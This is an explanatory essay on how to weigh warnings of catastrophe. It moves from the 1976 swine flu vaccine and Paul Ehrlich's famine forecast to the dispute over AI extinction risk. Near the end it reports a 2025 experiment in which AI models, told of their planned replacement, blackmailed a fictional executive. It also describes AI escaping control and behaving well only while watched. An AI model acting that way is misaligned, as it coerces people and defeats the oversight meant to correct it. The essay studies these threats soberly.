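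Officials at the CDC feared that people would accuse them of crying wolf if they vaccinated everyone and no pandemic came, but that if they stored the vaccine and people died, the story would be that "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator". President Ford was also facing an election, and the journalist Christopher Klein writes that this left him little political choice but to approve the plan. The programme went ahead, the pandemic didn't arrive, and the next administration dismissed Sencer.

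### Using incentives as evidence

An incentive matters to the extent that it would make somebody give the same warning whether or not the danger was real. Suppose an environmental charity would warn about a chemical 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe. Its warning is 1.5 times as likely if the chemical is dangerous, so a reader who had put the chance of danger at 10% should raise it only to 14%. Suppose instead that the manufacturer's safety chief would warn publicly 30% of the time if the chemical were dangerous and 1% of the time if it were safe. That warning is 30 times as likely if the chemical is dangerous, so the same reader should raise the chance to 77%. The charity may still be right, but its warning is weak evidence because it would probably have warned people even if the chemical were safe.

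This calculation is for readers who know only that somebody gave a warning. If the charity publishes its measurements, readers can judge those directly, and the charity's motives matter much less, though they can still help readers work out what might be missing. A speaker who gains from alarm may leave out milder outcomes and the conditions behind the number, while one who gains from calm is more likely to leave out long-term effects and the people most at risk.

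In 1976 two congressmen suggested that the swine flu programme might be a "rip-off" that would enrich vaccine manufacturers. Their suspicion was a good reason to examine the contracts, but it had no bearing on whether the virus would return. Researchers in Britain produced evidence about the virus itself when they gave it to six volunteers and only four developed even minor symptoms. Six people are too few to settle how dangerous a virus is.

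## Two warnings assessed from start to finish

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that everyone on Earth would die if anyone built an artificial superintelligence, a machine much more capable than people at almost every mental task. Readers can compare Ehrlich's prediction with what happened and with what people knew in 1968, but they can judge the warning about AI only against the evidence so far.

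### Ehrlich's prediction in four parts

In the prologue of his bestseller *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich predicted that "hundreds of millions" of people, meaning at least 200 million, would starve to death by the end of the 1970s. He gave no probability, but he wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, so he was claiming near-certainty. He also left no condition that could excuse a failure, because he wrote that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project, *The battle to feed humanity is over*, 2026).

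The date varies between quotations. The version in edgyoptimist's *False Prophets of Doom*, an essay on Ehrlich's death in March 2026, adds the 1980s.

Ehrlich was more careful elsewhere in the book. In a passage quoted in American Vision's *Left needs fact checker*, he wrote that the misery of 1968 would continue for perhaps two decades if the optimists were right, and that "massive famines" would come by the early 1980s at the latest if the pessimists were. He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and that people should plan as if they were right. This claim is much weaker because it allows that the optimists might be right and gives no death toll.

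He later became more specific. According to Retro Report, he forecast that 65 million of the people who starved would be Americans.

### What people knew in 1968

According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970, an average of 13 million per decade. Ehrlich was therefore predicting more famine deaths in ten years than there had been in the previous hundred.

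A reader in 1968 would have found an even lower base rate. About 30 million of those deaths happened in China around 1960, but the Chinese authorities and some Western observers denied at the time that there was a famine. Researchers could not investigate the death toll systematically until the early 1980s (Our World in Data, 2017). Without China, the average was about 10 million a decade.

Another starting point is Steinhardt's list of past catastrophes, which has 11 events between 1500 and 1968 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. That makes the chance of such an event about 2.4% a year. The world had about 3.5 billion people in 1968, so 200 million deaths would have been nearly 6% of humanity. Steinhardt's rule is that an event six times as deadly is about a sixth as likely, which makes the chance about 0.4% a year, or 4% over the decade. Even that is too high for famine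 alone, because the list includes wars and epidemics.

There were good reasons to go above 4%. Asia's population was growing fast, crop yields in India and Pakistan had long been stagnant, and the Indian state of Bihar had a severe drought in 1966 and 1967. Even the plant breeder Norman Borlaug, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on wheat and was not pessimistic about farming, recalled in *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (1970) that widespread famine in southern Asia had "appeared inevitable only five years ago".

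By 1968 there was also evidence against the warning. Borlaug's team in Mexico had bred short, stiff-stemmed wheat that could produce two or three times as much grain as older varieties with enough fertiliser and water. Pakistan and India imported 600 tons of the seed between them in 1965 to test on farms. After good results, India imported 18,000 tons in 1966 and Pakistan 42,000 tons in 1967.

All of this was public. In March 1968 William Gaud, the head of the US foreign aid agency, named the "green revolution" in a speech (Gaud 1968, *The Green Revolution*). He estimated that farmers would plant the improved varieties on 16 million acres in Asia that year and perhaps twice as many the next, and said that the critical food problem of the next 20 years "can be solved".

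Gaud was asking for money, so he had a reason to sound hopeful, but he did not promise success. The new crops needed imported fertiliser, farm credit and fair prices, and Congress had just cut the president's request for economic aid by nearly 30%. Borlaug later warned that the gains were limited to a few crops and mostly to irrigated land. A careful forecaster in 1968 could therefore have been very worried about famine in Asia, but couldn't have been sure that hundreds of millions would die whatever anyone did.

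### How many people starved

The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) lists the famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. Six of them happened wholly or mostly in the 1970s.

| Famine | Estimated deaths | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 1974 | 1,500,000 | Floods, the legacy of civil war, a halt in US food aid |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1,210,000 | Khmer Rouge policies, including enforced starvation |
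| Henan, China, 1975 | 230,000 | Floods and a failure of relief |
| Ethiopia, 1973–74 | 200,000 | Drought, feudalism and a failure of relief |
| East Timor, 1975–79 | 103,000 | Indonesia's war against rebels |
| Sahel, West Africa, 1969–74 | 101,000 | Drought and poverty among nomads |

They add up to about 3.3 million deaths. The famine in Biafra, a breakaway region of Nigeria, killed another 1.3 million, but mostly before 1970. Our World in Data's older list, which includes some smaller famines and leaves out two of these, gives 2.1 to 4.3 million for the decade. Ehrlich's lowest possible figure was therefore about 60 times too high, and historians' disagreements about the numbers are far too small to explain the gap. Adding the 1980s brings the total only to about 5 million.

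Most of these deaths also don't fit his explanation that there would be too many people for the available food. Khmer Rouge rule and the war in East Timor account for about two-fifths of them. Even in crowded Bangladesh, the economist Martin Ravallion found no significant drop in food production or food per person. According to Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013), floods led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation then pushed prices beyond what the poor could pay.

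The New York Times called Ehrlich's forecasts "premature" in its obituary, and the Genetic Literacy Project strongly objects to the word. It would be fair if the deaths had come later, but famines killed fewer than 9 million people from 1970 to 2022. The World Peace Foundation warns that deaths have risen again in recent years, and names the famine in Sudan. That danger is serious, but the foundation attributes most of the recent famines on its list to war, so they are poor evidence that Ehrlich was right but early.

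### How much the new crops explain

The success of the new crops doesn't excuse Ehrlich's forecast, but it could mean he had noticed a real danger. It therefore matters how much of the difference between his forecast and what happened was due to action.

By 1970, India's annual wheat harvest was 63% larger than the record crop of 1965, and Pakistan's was 83% larger. Together they were producing an extra 11.5 million tons a year, enough to feed about 57 million people if each needs roughly 200 kilograms of grain a year. Not all of these people would have starved without it, since governments could have imported more grain and families could have eaten less, but the extra wheat was a large buffer against a bad year.

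Evenson and Gollin studied a longer period in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, and concluded that modern varieties had contributed to large increases in crop production and that consumers generally benefited from lower food prices. The gains were uneven, and Mantell (2003) reported that farmers in sub-Saharan Africa did particularly badly. The advocacy group IATP denies that the green revolution was a primary cause of the fall in hunger, and argues that correlation doesn't prove causation. That is a fair objection to the simple claim that new seeds ended famine, but a less convincing reason to think the seeds made no difference in India and Pakistan, where harvests rose soon after farmers planted them.

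Other kinds of action also saved lives. When an extreme drought hit the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972 and 1973, the government employed as many as 5 million people there on public works so that they could buy food. Estimates of the death toll range from almost none to 130,000. Our World in Data also credits better transport, trade and relief, fewer wars, and the spread of democracy for the long decline in famine deaths.

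Without the new crops and the relief, the 1970s might well have been much worse. But even the Chinese famine, the deadliest on record, killed about 30 million people. For famine to kill 200 million, several disasters of that size would have had to happen within ten years while governments failed to respond to any of them.

### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought that population growth would make resources more abundant, because high prices would lead people to find new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. In October 1980 he and Ehrlich made a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. Their price fell by 36% after inflation, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque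 for $576.07. The cheque was for more than 36% of $1,000 because it was in 1990 dollars, which bought less than 1980 dollars.

The bet was a good way to settle an argument because both men agreed beforehand on the outcome, the date and the source of evidence, and the loser paid. But the result was weaker evidence than many of Simon's admirers think. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) worked out who would have won the bet in each of the 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them, with an average gain of 10.5%. The period the two men happened to choose was one of the 15 worst for him.

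*Luck or Skill?* probably overstates the strength of its evidence, because its ten-year periods overlap. The period starting in 1950 shares nine years with the period starting in 1951, so the 98 bets cover only about ten separate decades. McClintick and Emmett looked only at ten separate decades and found that Simon would have won five.

*Luck or insight*, a reply to Kiel and colleagues, priced the metals in the hours an American blue-collar worker would have to work to buy them. By that measure, Simon wins 54.2% of the bets, or 69.9% if the wars are left out. The reply justifies leaving them out by citing a clause that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on the closing date. Hours of work are a sensible measure of what people can afford, but Ehrlich and Simon bet on prices adjusted for inflation, and on those terms the replay favours Ehrlich.

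All this suggests that ten years of metal prices are weak evidence for choosing between the two theories. Prices also depend on recessions, cartels and wars. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, adds that prices reflect how scarce one resource is compared with another, not how much is left. Suppose the metals had a 60% chance of getting cheaper by 1990 if Simon's theory was right and a 40% chance if Ehrlich's was (both numbers are made up). The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who started at 50% should have raised their confidence in Simon's theory only to 60%.

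The bet also came too late to test the famine forecast, and it didn't include food. The wheat harvests of 1968 to 1970 were a much better early test. Harvests in two of the hungriest countries rose by more than half in five years, which would have been very surprising if Ehrlich was right that no programme could help. Other experts noticed the increase, and when the World Food Congress met in The Hague in 1970, TIME reported that food experts, who had once regularly forecast famine, now rarely did.

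### Was Ehrlich alarmist?

The prediction in the prologue was alarmist when he wrote it. The number of deaths since then confirms that it was wrong, but we can judge it alarmist without knowing that number. He was almost certain of a disaster far larger than any famine on record, and he said nothing could prevent it even though farmers were already planting crops that might. Telling people that nothing could help was also harmful, because anyone who believed it had little reason to pay for the fertiliser Gaud was requesting.

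His more careful version is easier to defend. In 1968 the evidence supported a warning that famines could kill millions in Asia within 15 years unless harvests rose quickly, and governments were right to plan for that even if it probably wouldn't happen. Reasonable people can disagree about whether most of the evidence favoured the pessimists, as Ehrlich thought, because the answer depends on how much someone in 1968 should have trusted two or three years of good results with new seeds. "Massive" is also too vague to score, since the famine in Bangladesh might count.

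*The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) argues that the basic message of *The Population Bomb* had become even more important. That message, about the dangers of population growth, may be worth discussing, but it is a different claim from the book's prediction, which gave a date and a death toll.

### Two warnings about AI

Some people who warn about AI think it will almost certainly kill everyone, and others think there is a small but serious chance that it will. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Lawfare quotes their thesis in full. The weaker claim is easiest to check in the form that the Forecasting Research Institute used in its 2022 tournament.

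| | Yudkowsky and Soares | The 2022 tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Everyone on Earth dies | AI causes human extinction |
| Date | None | By 2100 |
| Probability | Near-certain | 3% (median expert), 0.38% (median superforecaster) |
| Condition | Somebody builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding | None |

The authors write that they "do not mean that as hyperbole", as Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* notes. But Reason also says they believe that AI research will inevitably produce such machines, which drops the "if" from their title. They do expect people to build a superintelligence sooner or later unless somebody stops them, but they want governments to do that, which would make no sense if they thought it was inevitable.

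To turn their claim into a forecast for 2100, we need to estimate the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence by then. If that chance is 60%, and the chance that everyone then dies is 95%, the overall risk is 57%. Someone who agreed with them about the 95% but expected a worldwide ban to hold might put the overall risk at 10%.

### How sure each step would have to be

The argument for extinction by 2100 has roughly four steps:

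- People build a superintelligence by 2100.
- They fail to give it the goals they want.
- It escapes their control.
- The loss of control kills everyone.

For the first step, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no law of physics keeps machines less intelligent than people. For the second, they point out that engineers arrange billions of numbers and let a training process adjust them, rather than writing a modern AI system line by line. The system is therefore "grown, not crafted", and nobody can simply read its goals off the result. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose control of the machine by default.

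The overall probability is very sensitive to how likely each step is, given the ones before it. For simplicity, the table uses the same probability for all four steps.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all four |
|---|---|
| 98.7% | 95% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 42% | 3% |
| 25% | 0.4% |

The median expert's estimate is eight times the median superforecaster's, but the gap could arise from the expert giving each of the four steps a 42% chance and the superforecaster giving each 25%. Neither figure is extreme. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim requires far more confidence. It takes the first step for granted, but each of the other three would still have to be more than 98% likely for the combined probability to reach 95%.

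This kind of calculation can also make a risk look too small. Almost any event looks improbable if you divide it into enough steps and give each one a modest probability, and there may be other routes to the same disaster. The table shows what someone has to believe to defend a particular total, but not which row is right.

Critics say the book's evidence is not strong enough for the top row. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that it relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. They have a stake in this, since their own critics say their work on AI will destroy the world, but readers can check the complaint against the book. Some people who share the authors' fears are also less certain than they are. *Book Review* agrees that many more people should be working on the problem, but is less confident that a superintelligence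 would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky's record gives little reason to accept near-certainty on his word. In the early 2000s he predicted that his institute would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010", according to *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile essay in Truthdig. He was badly overconfident about the same technology then, though one bad forecast about timing doesn't refute an argument about what such a machine would do.

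### What the surveys asked

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues identify a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues as the most recent large survey of AI experts as of early 2026. Grace's team ran it in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025. They invited people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those invited. Different groups answered three versions of the question about extinction.

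| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| The same, because people are unable to control advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

The headline "AI experts see a 5% chance of human extinction" would be wrong, because the 5% also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose power over their lives. A minority of very worried respondents raise the means above the medians.

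The answers are also inconsistent. Disaster through loss of control is one kind of AI disaster, so it can't be more likely than AI disaster in general. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have doubled the median. Sarma and colleagues report that wording can also shift by 10 to 15 years the same experts' predictions of when advanced AI will arrive.

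The survey's response rate was 15%, so the typical respondent's views may differ from the typical AI researcher's. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, or researchers who expected AI to transform the world soon may have been too busy working on it to reply. The survey shows that many people in the field take the danger seriously, but we can't use it to determine whether the risk is 5% or 1%.

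The tournament has different weaknesses. Its participants spent months on the subject, but 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction. Participants who gave high odds of a catastrophe from AI also tended to give high odds of one from engineered diseases or nuclear war, which suggests some of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is. Participants who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates, though this may only mean that they were closer to the majority.

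Both groups made their forecasts in 2022, so their numbers are old for a subject that changes this fast. Still, even the superforecasters, the sceptical group, did not call the risk negligible. They put the risk of extinction through AI at 0.38%, about five times their figure for nuclear war, 0.074%.

### Which past cases resemble AI

Much of the argument is about which history to compare AI with.

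| Past cases | Who uses them | What they are evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes, rockets and nuclear weapons, which once seemed unattainable | People who are worried | Whether somebody can build a superintelligence |
| Large animals that died out after humans arrived | People who are worried | What a more capable competitor might do |
| New technologies in general, none of which has killed 1% of humanity within a decade | Sceptics | How often inventions lead to catastrophe |
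| Failed predictions of doom, such as Ehrlich's | Sceptics | How far to trust people who give such warnings |

The aeroplane comparison supports only the first of the four steps, because a machine can be possible without being deadly. The extinct animals are a better comparison for the later steps, but they didn't design, train and test the humans who displaced them. Sceptics have the longest list of cases, with thousands of inventions, but almost none of those could make its own plans, so their good record may be weak evidence about one that can. Failed predictions are the weakest guide, for the reasons given earlier, and Ehrlich's mistake about wheat has no bearing on how AI systems acquire their goals.

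### Can such uncertain numbers guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can get a probability from past cases, from a well-tested theory or from personal judgement. Insurers can count car crashes, and astronomers can calculate the paths of asteroids, but there are no past AI extinctions to count and no tested theory of superintelligence. Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, and nobody can check how well they judge events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that putting a number on such a judgement makes it look more reliable than it is.

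They wanted governments to choose policies that would do some good whether the risk turned out to be large or tiny, and they did not conclude that it was zero.

Sarma and colleagues agree with much of the diagnosis. They write that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against, and they advise governments not to build plans around a single estimate. But they draw a different lesson, that forecasts about AI can help governments decide what to prepare for even if nobody trusts the exact numbers. Similarly, military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and would be terrible.

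Another reply is that if a government refuses to spend money on a danger because the odds are unknown, it is acting as if they were low. By the cost-loss rule, a rough range of odds may be enough to show whether a policy is worth its cost.

Suppose a safety law would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, it would save an average of 24 million lives if the risk is 3% and 3 million if it is 0.38%. A cheap law would be worth passing either way, so the government needn't settle which group is right. But when the institute asked the public for odds instead of percentages, the answer was 1 in 15 million. If that is the true risk, the law would save about 53 lives on average. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here, because nobody can show from a track record that such a low figure is wrong.

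Sarma and colleagues point out that even with a reliable estimate of 3%, a government would not know whether a particular action would change the odds. The hardest cases are expensive measures such as a worldwide ban on advanced AI. These may be worthwhile if the risk is 10% but not if it is 0.1%, and we can't tell from the existing estimates which figure is closer to the truth.

### Faster progress is not the same as loss of control

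AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. The tournament's experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%. The experts' probability was 3.7 times as high, so someone who had trusted both groups equally on the speed of AI should now favour the experts by 79% to 21%. Between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task also moved from 2060 to 2047.

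This is evidence about the first step, that people will build a superintelligence, and doesn't test whether they could control one. If the superforecasters gave each of the four steps 25%, raising the first to 100% would increase their total only from 0.38% to about 1.5%. Faster progress could increase it further by leaving less time for safety research, but that needs a separate argument.

The speed of AI progress will probably remain a poor test of the wider dispute. The institute found that the most and least worried participants gave similar answers about 45 shorter-term indicators, even though they disagreed widely about extinction. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments watch for AI systems that complete weeks-long software projects without help, or that do more than half of all AI research. Either would be a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but a sceptic about extinction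 could predict either one without contradicting their own view.

Tests of control examine how AI systems behave when their instructions conflict with something else. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, published an experiment with 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, researchers let a model read a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of the runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

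The result is good evidence that the companies' training in 2025 did not reliably prevent harmful behaviour, which is part of the second step. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have been continuing the story in the way the emails seemed to suggest. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test, which is some evidence against this explanation, although a model's account of its own beliefs may be unreliable.

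Suppose people who expect AI to escape human control would have put the chance of blackmail in an experiment like this at 90%, and sceptics at 60% (both numbers are made up). Seeing blackmail should then raise an undecided reader's probability that AI will escape human control from 50% to 60%. The experiment would have been much more informative if both sides had published their estimates beforehand.

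Better tests would look for the same behaviour in ordinary work that wasn't designed to provoke it. Researchers could also check whether the behaviour becomes more or less common as models become more capable, and whether training that removes it in one situation also removes it in situations the trainers didn't anticipate. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that the training will often fail in those unanticipated situations.

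An AI system that can recognise a test might behave well only while people are watching, so passing is weaker evidence of safety than failing is of danger. This concern is reasonable, but it can't justify dismissing every good result. If people treat bad behaviour as a sign of danger and good behaviour as a sign that the system is hiding something, no experiment can count against the warning, and Barnett and colleagues would be right to call it unfalsifiable. People who give the warning can avoid this by naming a test that a deceptive system would probably fail, such as an inspection of its internal workings, and saying how much a pass would reassure them.

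### How well the evidence supports each AI warning

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is alarmist in the sense used here because it expresses much more certainty than the evidence supports. The chain of steps is the decisive check, and nobody has shown that each step is more than 98% likely. Nobody has observed a superintelligence either. The claim could still be true. Reasonable people disagree most about whether developers can learn to shape an AI system's goals by studying weaker systems, and whether they would get a second chance after a serious failure. Someone who answers no to both could defend giving the claim a high probability, but not near-certainty.

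The weaker warning is that AI has a chance of between a few tenths of 1% and several per cent of causing human extinction by 2100. This is not alarmist as long as the speaker presents the numbers as judgements. The most important check here is where the numbers come from. They come from people who have thought hard about the question but have no record of forecasting anything like it, so the numbers aren't reliable enough to support a precise figure. They are still enough to make it unreasonable to dismiss the danger without an argument. People can reasonably disagree about which past cases AI resembles and how much a government should spend based on such estimates.

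A fair headline might read: "Forecasters disagree widely about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity by 2100. In one 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and nobody has a reliable way to check either figure."
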